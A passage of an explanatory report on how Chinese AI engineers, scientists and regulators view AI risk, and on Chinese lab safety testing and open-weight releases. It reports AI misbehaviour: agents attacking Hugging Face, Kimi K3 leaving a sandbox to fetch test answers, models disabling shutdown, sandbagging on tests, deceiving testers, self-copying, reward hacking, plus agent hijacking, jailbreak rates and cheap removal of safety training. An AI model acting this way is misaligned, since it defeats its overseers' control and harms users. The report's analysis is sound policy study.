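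Afra Wang, the only member of the group who had grown up in China, trusted the line about being replaced less than the others did. In *Mandate of AI* she calls it "the wisdom of what not to say". When foreigners might write down anything he says, an engineer can safely talk about losing his own job.

A conversation in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* supports her suspicion. A respected Chinese AI policy expert told the group that safety researchers in China were concerned because any ordinary person could now drive progress in frontier models. The writer asked whether open-source AI worried the expert, who paused briefly and said no.

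Technicians at Moonshot were the most directly dismissive, telling Lingua Sinica's writer that AI safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their own models, because the company had too little compute. One of them worried more about AI's effect on jobs than about existential risk.

Their argument is partly right, since a lab can't lose control of a superintelligence it can't build. But a model can be dangerous long before it is superintelligent. Within months, Moonshot's own Kimi K3 had completed a full attack on a simulated company network.

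Another developer on the tour, who trained agents for one of the companies, was already dealing with such behaviour and said that the main difficulty was stopping the agent from hacking websites. The team had built its own safety framework, drawing partly on METR's work. At least one Chinese team had therefore seen a small version of the problem in its own products about two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

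Lingua Sinica's writer warns that the hosts wanted to make a good impression and that the group met only a few people at each company. A reader who claimed to work at one of the visited labs commented on Lambert's Interconnects article that Chinese labs are more tribal than Lambert had thought, and that people probably hadn't wanted to show this to a visitor. If staff hid something as ordinary as rivalry, they could also have hidden doubts about their employer's work.

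### Two engineers who follow the argument

H, the anonymous engineer whom Wang interviewed for about three hours in 2025, once studied in California and knows the American debate well. According to afraw, he starts his day on X and argues on LessWrong, a forum where many of the people most worried about AI write. He deleted Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, after ChatGPT came out, because he found only recycled opinions there. Wang writes that, apart from his location, H could be any engineer at Anthropic or Google.

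That is clearly true of what he reads, but less clearly true of what he believes. H recalls that in 2023 he and other practitioners were thrilled by the technology and hadn't yet developed today's "AI doom anxiety". He doesn't say whether he feels that anxiety now. He complains of "metaphysical poverty" in China's AI scene, where everyone is too busy building to ask what the technology fundamentally is. He can think of perhaps only one person in the industry, Liang Wenfeng, who is truly committed to AGI.

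H shows that a Chinese engineer can know the warnings of AI catastrophe well without adopting them. Wang assumes there are countless engineers like him, but she met him while touring China with American technology writers, when she was likely to meet unusually international people. She also restructured the conversation as she translated it, so some of the wording may be hers.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a more personal account on his WeChat blog on 13 September. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates long passages of it. Liu writes kernels for chips, and he expects AI to match him at this within six months to a year. That is plausible, since Moonshot says an early version of K3 already did most of its kernel optimisation.

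Liu imagines two futures. In the one he calls communism, AI makes everyone much better off. The other resembles the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies control most resources and nearly everyone else has only weak AI. He distrusts OpenAI and especially Anthropic, and compares Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

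Liu's complaint makes sense only if AI becomes enormously powerful. He disagrees with Anthropic's chief executive about who would misuse that power. The *New York Times* published his Hitler comparison, which by itself makes him sound like a nationalist who dismisses warnings about AI.

Liu also fears the race he is taking part in. He reasons that if he slowed down or sabotaged training, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Jacob Coxon saw a similar problem at Anthropic, but he resigned. Liu stays at DeepSeek because he hopes that cheap, open models will keep a few companies from controlling AI. They might, but criminals could use them too.

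In the passages Zhang translated, Liu doesn't discuss AI escaping human control. This is weak evidence about whether he fears it, because he openly censors himself elsewhere in the post. He cuts short his description of the happier future, saying it might otherwise not get past the censors.

Liu's post also conflicts with Wang's claim in May that people in Chinese AI "simply don't think about the race at all". This is partly because Wang was writing about a race between countries, while Liu mostly describes one between companies. The mood had probably changed too. Liu posted the day after Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI and keeping China behind, and readers on Zhihu and the social network Xiaohongshu overwhelmingly supported Liu.

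### The "Chernobyl moment" in Beijing

Will Knight of *WIRED* told a much more alarming story in *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*. In June he had attended a conference hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, in the city's Zhongguancun technology district. Sessions covered subjects from recursive self-improvement (RSI) to humanoid robots.

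The report takes its theme from a warning by an American, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT who joined by video. He said almost everyone in AI agrees that it doesn't need "a Chernobyl moment", according to Bai (2026), in *USA e Cina si combattono su tutto, tranne che sul rischio IA*. Casper didn't specify what sort of event he meant. The comparison covers both a disaster like the 1986 nuclear accident and the lasting loss of public trust that followed it. A researcher who cares mainly about AI's success could fear the loss of trust more than the disaster.

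The Chinese researchers were mostly worried about hacking. Lin Yun, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, expects AI to help attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. He wants countries to agree on safety principles and technical standards without revealing sensitive details. The participants thought misuse by cybercriminals was more likely than a rebellion by AI, according to Spider's Web's *Świat czeka na katastrofę AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026).

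Knight said on a WIRED podcast in August that some Chinese researchers had raised another worry with him, that fast, opaque AI trading systems might cause a sudden financial crash. He thought people were more concerned about an accident like that, or about an agent on a hacking spree, than about AI taking over.

Knight's report therefore contradicts the *Wall Street Journal* much less than its headline suggests. He also found that safety came up often when he visited companies, though much of the talk was about making agents reliable, which companies that sell agents have good commercial reasons to do.

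Knight did meet one researcher who studies loss of control directly, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai who tests whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers, look for resources and adapt to escape control. Knight said the models do this "with a little bit of nudging". Pan Xudong and other Fudan researchers had reported in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba could copy themselves, and Pan later told a safety conference that the risk was no longer confined to science fiction, according to Hürriyet. The experiments show that today's models already have an ability that would make them hard to contain, though a model that copies itself when nudged won't necessarily do so on its own.

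Three Americans went to Shanghai and Beijing in April to make "the American case" on loss of control of AI. They concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*. Chinese experts who agree to such meetings are probably more interested in the subject than most.

A source at a leading Chinese AI company told Knight that safety concerns were one reason the most advanced models are no longer released as open source. Xu heard a commercial reason on his trip. Hardly anyone can run a model of a trillion parameters or more locally, so some labs see no point in giving one away when they could charge for access. Both reasons may be true, but an anonymous company source would naturally prefer to cite safety.

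### Three senior scientists

The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the public statements of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. It covers them partly because they are among the most vocal on safety, so it can't show what most senior scientists think. Most of their statements were in Chinese for Chinese audiences, so they were probably not trying mainly to reassure foreigners.

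Huang, a professor at Peking University and the chairman of BAAI, was writing about machines that surpass the human brain as early as 2015. He hoped they would be less narrow-minded than people but admitted they might be "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper that named three sources of danger from AGI: models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness", which seems to mean that an AI could evade human control. According to the essay, the paper is muddled because it proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values and then calls this extremely difficult.

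Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In 2025 he argued instead for faster work on defences, saying that if a spear is too sharp, people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt the spear. His institute, BAAI, hasn't become a major producer of safety research, so its work doesn't fully match what he says.

Huang has generally expected AGI around 2045, though he thinks there is already work to do. The engineers in the *Wall Street Journal* report also think truly dangerous AI is far away, but they take this as a reason not to worry.

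Zhou heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institute. He worries mainly that safety research is falling behind AI's abilities. His "AI-45° Law" holds that the two should advance at the same rate, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph. There is no common scale for safety and ability, so the law is more a statement of priorities than a test a lab could pass or fail. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the American podcast host Nathan Labenz says that China is clearly below the line today and that people in Chinese AI don't much dispute this.

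Zhou's laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, which is better evidence of his concern than his slogan about building "safe AI" instead of making AI safe afterwards. That claim is less convincing because, according to the essay, SafeWork-R1, the main model in this line of research, went through much the same training as other advanced language models.

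Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China, was the closing speaker at January's AGI-Next summit. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He was talking about neural networks that behave unpredictably, which is closer to an accident than to an AI that nobody can stop. Still, his remark counters the view of engineers who feel safe because AI is immature, since an immature system can be unreliable in ways that a better one wouldn't be.

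At the time, Zhang Bo dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons and worried more about fraud with faked video and audio. He has also warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than they are. He believes that intelligence and obedience conflict, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. He is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so his interest in the subject is commercial as well as scientific.

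The table separates misuse, accidents, loss of control, and the race itself, including its effect on who ends up with power.

| Person | Work | Danger stressed | View of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers in the *Wall Street Journal* | Top Chinese labs | None reported | Existential threat is distant |
| Moonshot technicians | Model development | Job losses (one person) | Little need to study superintelligence |
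| Unnamed agent developer | Training agents | Accidents: agents that hack websites | None reported |
| H | Open-source AI | None stated | None stated |
| Liu Shengyu | Kernels at DeepSeek | The race, and control of AI by a few companies | None in the translated passages |
| Lin Yun | Cybersecurity research | Misuse by hackers | None reported |
| Pan Xudong | AI safety research | Loss of control through self-copying | A real problem that needs study |
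| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of BAAI | Loss of control, and slow harms such as poor AI-written text | Serious, though AGI may be 20 years away |
| Zhou Bowen | Head of Shanghai AI Laboratory | The race: abilities outpacing safety | Needs research as AI advances |
| Zhang Bo | Professor at Tsinghua | Misuse and accidents | Will happen if machines surpass people |

### Whether the job explains the answer

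The simplest explanation for the contrast is that the interviewers talked to different people. The *Wall Street Journal* and the travellers talked to engineers who have to get the next model working. Knight went to a conference where safety was a major theme, so he was likely to meet people who study it. Senior scientists also have more time to think about the distant future, and more standing to discuss it in public.

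Some people don't fit this explanation. Liu is an engineer, yet he takes the prospect of superhuman AI very seriously. So does the reader who claimed to work at one of the visited labs, who wrote that superintelligence needs people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence", and that an engineering mindset and power often overwhelm such concerns. The reader's identity is unconfirmed, but the comment differs from what the visitors heard in conference rooms.

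Some safety specialists don't fit either. Cai used to study AI safety, but in Hürriyet's translation he says "we" when explaining that people in China consider the technology very young. Liang Fang, who leads work on safety and governance at Concordia, a Beijing consultancy, told the *New York Times* that people see AI as a companion, not an existential threat. Liang may have been describing Chinese culture without sharing the view. Both remarks are translations of translations.

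The groups also overlap, since many of the young people puzzled by Lambert's questions are PhD students, who belong to universities as much as to companies. The scientists who issue warnings are much older and lead institutions, so it is hard to tell whether profession, age or rank matters most. In the 2023 expert survey, researchers in industry and academia worldwide gave the same median estimate of the chance of extinction, so the employer alone probably doesn't explain much.

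A comparison with American engineers has a similar problem. Matt Sheehan told the Center for Humane Technology in 2025 that the founders of the leading American labs believed AGI could bring almost infinite benefits or wipe out humanity. Such companies attract people who share that belief, as Anthropic attracted Coxon, so their staff may be as unusual among American engineers as H is among Chinese ones. Sheehan also said many people in China share some of Silicon Valley's beliefs.

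What people work on explains their fears better than where they work. The agent developer worried about agents that hack websites, Lin about hackers, and the Fudan researchers about models that copy themselves. Liu, who is watching AI learn his craft, worries about who will own it. If this pattern holds, engineers who train agents should be among the first in the labs to take loss of control seriously. But the pattern comes from only about a dozen people, and technicians at Moonshot, which also builds agents, called safety research overrated.

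Some of the people who shrugged off Lambert's questions may have changed their minds since the nine-day tour, which ended two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the engineers in the *Wall Street Journal* report, published two months after the attack, still saw an existential threat as distant.

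## What Chinese labs do about dangerous capabilities

The binding rules for Chinese AI labs mostly concern what a chatbot may say to the public. The labs largely decide for themselves whether to test a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, or to escape human control. They publish much less about such tests than the leading American companies, though some probably run tests they don't publish. In 2026 several labs also began to delay or restrict parts of their releases.

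### What the law requires

China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess its safety and register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before offering it to the public in mainland China. The rules don't cover models that a company only uses internally, so a lab could use an unregistered model for months to help build the next one.

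The detailed test comes from TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body. In a 2024 document that later became a national standard, TC260 listed 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank that covers these risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate questions, so that a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

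These pass marks suit offensive content better than catastrophic risk, because occasional failures are tolerable for insults but not for help with a pathogen. If a model refuses 95% of requests for help with a weapon and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer.

Regulators' priorities match the test. People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and that biological and chemical misuse gets comparatively little attention. Labs follow the rules but already find them burdensome. Some argued that American chip controls make safety worse, because a lab that is short of compute will test less thoroughly. This is plausible, but a shortage of compute doesn't explain why labs publish so little about the tests they do run.

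The AI clause in China's revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, creates no new binding duties for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI.

Rules on agents are changing faster. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* says the popularity of OpenClaw, an agent ordinary people could run, made agent safety a national concern. In May the CAC and two other government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and said users should still make the final decision, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, says would be the first in the world.

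### Framework 3.0 on self-acceleration and loss of control

The fullest official Chinese account of AI's dangers is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, and released it on 14 September at the opening of China's cybersecurity week.

In the preface to its framework, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models optimise their own learning and improve recursively. This describes recursive self-improvement (RSI), though TC260 doesn't use the term. It adds that people need to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will escape human prediction and control. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times.

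The framework is most specific about behaviour that developers have already seen. TC260 writes that a model trying to finish a task may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled their shutdown mechanisms, and of models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test. It also describes models that escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to raise their test scores, which closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

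TC260 defines safety broadly, listing foreign export controls that cut off chips and software among AI's inherent safety risks. It calls innovation the first priority. On catastrophic risks, it asks for active research into guidelines that everyone could accept, which is a weaker request than asking labs to meet such guidelines now.

The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it doesn't break the law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described version 2.0, from 2025, as a toolbox rather than new hard law. But Chinese regulators often turn such guidance into standards and then into rules for each industry. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 has five grades of risk and an annex on agents. Under the annex, each agent would have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person would have to approve its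 high-risk actions. The planned mandatory standard could make some of this binding.

Officials admit that testing lags behind these ambitions. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division of the CAC's technical support centre, said China urgently needs regular professional testing of models' guardrails and checks for poisoned training data, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) on 央广网, the state broadcaster's site. Another official described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Anthropic has proposed independent monitors inside the companies, but China hasn't, according to Outlook India.

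Chinese institutions also disagree about how urgent loss of control is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. On 1 September, the CAC official Wang Lihong urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems.

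### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed a set of AI safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems, and support research on frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* covers these pledges and frontier risks in the government's plans for technical standards.

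Zhipu had already made a stricter promise in May 2024, when it joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments arranged for a summit in Seoul. MiniMax signed later. Each signatory agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it couldn't keep below that point. The companies were to publish their thresholds by February 2025, but Zhipu missed the deadline.

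The Chinese commitments include testing but set no result that would oblige a company to stop. A signatory can therefore test a model, find a dangerous ability and release the model anyway without breaking its commitment. Neither set of commitments is enforceable, but outsiders can catch a company breaking a published threshold.

### What labs publish before a release

OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, sets two such thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, such as by helping people with limited training create known biological threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deploying it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks, and all three companies publish reports on how new models did in tests of biological,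 cyber and autonomous abilities.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took an estimated tenth of that, so a model like it could be close to the frontier and still fall outside the law.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, compared eight companies in its *AI Safety Index Report* of December 2025. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored well below them, as did the American companies xAI and Meta. All five had major gaps in their disclosure of risk assessments, safety frameworks and governance, including policies to protect whistleblowers.

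| Developer | Grade, December 2025 | Safety work published or reported | Outside tests of dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Thresholds; detailed test reports | Before release, by government institutes |
| OpenAI | C+ | Thresholds; detailed test reports | Before release, by government institutes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Thresholds; test reports | Some before release |
| Z.ai | D | GLM-5.3 released in stages; safety work before opening GLM-5.4 | On released models: hacking |
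| DeepSeek | D | Tests of R1's refusals; paper on agents; may withhold future weights | On released models: hacking, misuse, hijacking |
| Alibaba | D− | Signed the 2024 commitments | On an older Qwen model: self-copying |
| Moonshot | Not rated | Limits on help with cyberattacks, reported in October | On a released model: hacking |

The grades of Chinese and American companies overlap. xAI and Meta also got a D, and Z.ai scored slightly higher than Meta. Being based in China evidently doesn't make it harder for a company to reach the level of these two American rivals. The best companies weren't setting a high standard either. The institute criticised Anthropic for leaving out of its latest risk assessment a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it.

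The index is a year old, and Chinese labs have done more since. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and Moonshot's limits on cyber offence. DeepSeek's December warning that it might withhold future weights comes closest to a threshold for stopping, but it applies to releasing weights, not to training or internal use. DeepSeek would also judge for itself whether its safety margin was wide enough.

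### Testing that outsiders can't see

Labs may test for dangerous capabilities without publishing the results. The *South China Morning Post* reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills. DeepSeek didn't publish the results. The agent developer who told visitors this spring about agents hacking websites had a safety framework that outsiders had presumably never seen.

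Labs have several reasons to keep such tests private. Publishing results could show criminals what a model is good at, embarrass the company before a stock-market listing, or irritate officials. Registration also keeps safety assessments private, because companies submit them to the regulator rather than the public. A poor grade for disclosure is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness in China than in the United States, where companies have more to gain from publishing.

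When a lab keeps its test results private, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were any good, and other labs can't learn from them. The many people who run an open-weight model on their own machines also can't use the results to decide what safeguards to add.

Publishing more wouldn't necessarily make a lab safer. OpenAI had published its thresholds and long test reports well before its agents attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI and METR also published accounts of what went wrong, which other labs could use to secure their own sandboxes. No leading Chinese lab is known to have published a comparable investigation of its own agents.

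### Who could check the labs

China has a network of testing institutes but no single government body that tests frontier models before release. The most capable tester is probably Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory.

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets *red lines*, which a model must not cross, and *yellow lines*, which serve as early warnings. Developers can deploy a model below the yellow line, in the green zone, with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. On paper, a red result means suspending development or deployment.

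The laboratory then applied its framework to Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It found no model in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people, and for most models the laboratory couldn't rule out a yellow rating on biological and chemical risks. These results are from mid-2025, before models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were released.

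The laboratory has the technical skill to test frontier models partly because it trains large models itself, but this also means it would be judging competitors. Its OpenCompass system compares models on hundreds of benchmarks. But Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory could legally demand to see a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that a bad result would automatically affect the regulator's approval. Zhou's laboratory may have more influence through standards because, according to Concordia AI, he chairs a group that writes them for AI safety.

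The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has even less power over the labs. Its founders launched it in February 2025 around the AI summit in Paris and called it China's version of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

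CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. As of June 2025, it didn't test models itself, although some of its members did. Their tests included checking whether a model would advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the tests was sometimes unclear. Singer and colleagues think the association elevates experts who genuinely worry about catastrophe, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao. They suspect the government supports the association largely to have a voice in international discussions.

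This arrangement suits a government that doesn't want to slow its industry. CnAISDA can discuss catastrophic risk with foreigners without imposing requirements on Chinese developers. It also gives those experts a route to officials who could impose requirements later.

### How Chinese models did in safety tests

In a September 2025 evaluation, the American testing body CAISI gave DeepSeek and American models plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around refusals. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

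CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow the hidden instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran malicious software. Hijacking can therefore harm even users with harmless intentions if they give an agent access to their email.

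CAISI belongs to a government that wants customers to choose American AI, but DeepSeek's own tests found the same weakness. In material accompanying its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek reported that R1 without external filters gave unsafe answers to more than four-fifths of harmful requests disguised to get past its refusals. The filters on DeepSeek's service cut that share to below a tenth, but people who downloaded the model didn't get those filters.

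There is much less evidence on biology. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that R1 had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding rare information relevant to biological weapons, though he didn't think it was dangerous in this way yet. Anthropic is a competitor and released no data, so his claim is more a reason to test R1 independently than a finding to rely on.

To study loss of control, Pan Xudong's group at Fudan measured how often models could copy themselves. The group gave each model an agent set-up, instructions to replicate and ten attempts. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded nine times and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B five times.

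All these tests used models from 2024 or 2025. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks newer models, Chinese and foreign, in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It measures a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards separately, then combines them in a risk index. In May, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of the platform, it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

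An index built this way can rise even when safeguards improve, if abilities grow faster. The platform's new version may also explain part of the jump. But Concordia's May finding makes commercial sense. Customers and regulators notice when a chatbot helps a criminal, while an agent that would resist shutdown may look normal in everyday use.

The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. This is useful evidence because the criticism came from within China's system.

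### Kimi K3's loophole and DeepSeek's warning

In early August an American security company, Frontier Security, said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox during a test of how well the model could defend computers. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, Frontier Security ran the test, using a sandbox built on benchmark software from the British government's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* describes the sandbox itself as "from the British government's AI Security Institute", which could suggest that the institute ran the test.

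The sandbox was supposed to cut Kimi K3 off from the internet but left some access open. The model found this access while inspecting its environment, then found the test's published solutions online and used them. It didn't break into anyone's system, and it stopped once it had the answers. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, called this "specification gaming", which means meeting a task's literal requirements while defeating its purpose.

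So "escape" overstates what was mostly cheating on a test. OpenAI's agents went much further in July when they attacked Hugging Face. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that models from Anthropic and Meta had also left their sandboxes because of set-up errors. The Kimi K3 incident therefore doesn't show that Chinese models are unusually hard to contain.

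Singer argues that it is more serious in one respect. The American models in those cases were unreleased or had safeguards their testers had deliberately lowered, while anyone could already download Kimi K3. He says the public model lacks guardrails to stop it from cheating, which makes it "a very good hacking model". His evidence for this is a single incident, and his company works in AI security. But the British and American institutes had also found Kimi K3 capable of serious attacks, so he is right that its behaviour matters outside a laboratory.

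Moonshot didn't immediately respond to Reuters, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. By late October, Concordia AI had reported that Kimi had curbed cyber offence. Restrictions on Moonshot's own service wouldn't affect copies of Kimi K3 that people had downloaded.

DeepSeek has been more direct about the general problem. A paper co-written by Liang Wenfeng warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", as Thorbecke points out in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* In October Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's work on *reward hacking*, in which a model in training finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Kimi K3 did much the same in its test. A model that learns such habits in training could repeat them when working for customers.

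Liang didn't bring up the dangers of AGI with his investors, but he put his name to a paper on how today's agents misbehave. An agent that cheats is bad for business long before it threatens anyone's life, so labs can work hard on such faults, and help reduce the risk of losing control of AI, without sharing American fears of catastrophe. But commercial motives don't always make agents safer, since training an agent not to get caught cheating could satisfy customers while making it more deceptive.

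### Why nobody can recall an open model

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the refusals it learned in training, but not the filters and customer checks that surround a commercial service.

Further training can remove those refusals too. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research undid most of the safety training in a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 while keeping the model's general abilities. Removing refusals costs little because it takes far less data than teaching the model its skills. The cost would be higher for a model as large as Kimi K3, but tiny compared with the cost of training it from scratch.

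A company that finds a flaw in a hosted model can change the model for every customer the same day. With an open model, it can publish a safer version but can't make anyone delete the old one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, stresses this and adds that misuse is harder to prevent or trace outside a monitored service. TC260 lists the same two weaknesses of open models in Framework 3.0, writing that others can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms and that nobody can update every copy.

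A staged release reduces the danger but does not remove it. Trusted companies can use the model first to find and repair faults in their software, and the lab has time to notice problems. Once the lab releases the weights, it can no longer limit who uses the model.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested this in 2025 by removing texts about biological threats from the training data of small models. The models resisted learning the missing knowledge through up to 300 million tokens of further training, and their general abilities hardly suffered. They could still use such information when someone supplied it in a request. The method would also help much less with hacking, because a model that understands software well enough to repair it can usually find ways to attack it.

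### The case for openness

Open models also help with cyber defence. Graylin and colleagues report that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in its defence after the July attack because an American company's model had refused to help. Refusals meant to stop attackers can also keep victims from defending themselves, and a company with its own copy of a model doesn't need a foreign supplier's permission to use it in an emergency.

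Openness also allows independent testing, such as the American and British tests of GLM-5.2. Outsiders can test a closed model only if its owner lets them. TC260 criticizes closed models because one company designs their safeguards alone and others find those safeguards hard to audit. Tang Jie of Z.ai has also argued that security comes from broad scrutiny.

Outside scrutiny of open models is better at finding flaws than fixing them. When volunteers repair open-source software, most users have good reason to install the new version, but criminals who run an open model have no reason to switch to a safer one. Outside testing also comes too late if it begins only after the weights are public. A lab could get many of the benefits of outside scrutiny by letting independent testers examine a model before releasing it.

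Defenders of openness can also argue that a new model adds little danger if criminals can already do the same things with an existing one. This is a good argument for releasing models that are less capable than the best open models. It is weaker for a model that surpasses them, like Kimi K3, which had the best score of any open model on ExploitBench when the two institutes tested it. Closed American models scored higher, but their owners could refuse requests and ban customers.

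The size of the best models gives some protection, since few criminals can run a model with trillions of parameters at home. But criminals can rent computers or use a careless hosting company, and state-backed hackers have their own machines. Smaller models are also improving quickly.

Beijing hasn't banned open-weight releases. It introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn, but Concordia AI argued in October that they wouldn't end open-weight models. A lab with a dangerous new model can therefore still largely decide for itself whether to publish the weights, and no outside tester is known to have the power to block the release.

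## Why many Chinese engineers doubt the warnings

Observers offer five main explanations for why many Chinese engineers dismiss warnings of AI catastrophe: their models trail the American ones, they distrust the people who issue the warnings, they expect the state to stop any AI that misbehaves, they grew up with different ideas about technology, and their employers and government discourage them from sounding alarmed. All five could be true of the same engineer, but each implies something different about who should worry now and what would make others worry.

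| Explanation | Who should worry most | What should make worry spread |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | Engineers who have seen their own models behave dangerously | Chinese models catching up |
| Suspicion of motives | People who hear the warnings from sources they trust | Warnings that cost American companies something and don't ask China to stay behind |
| Trust in state control | People who doubt that officials can stop software | An incident that officials fail to contain |
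| Culture and history | People who grew up with Western stories about machines | Very little in the short run |
| Incentives and limits on speech | People who can speak anonymously or from abroad | Official permission to discuss the danger |

### Distance from the frontier

Zilan Qian explains the doubt by arguing that people at American labs see dangerous behaviour first because their models are more advanced. Some Chinese engineers and Huawei's Eric Xu have said much the same. If they are right, Chinese labs should become alarmed later than American labs by about as much as their models lag behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lag at six to seven months. Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April 2026 and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so engineers in China should see comparable behaviour in their own models between late 2026 and early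 2027.

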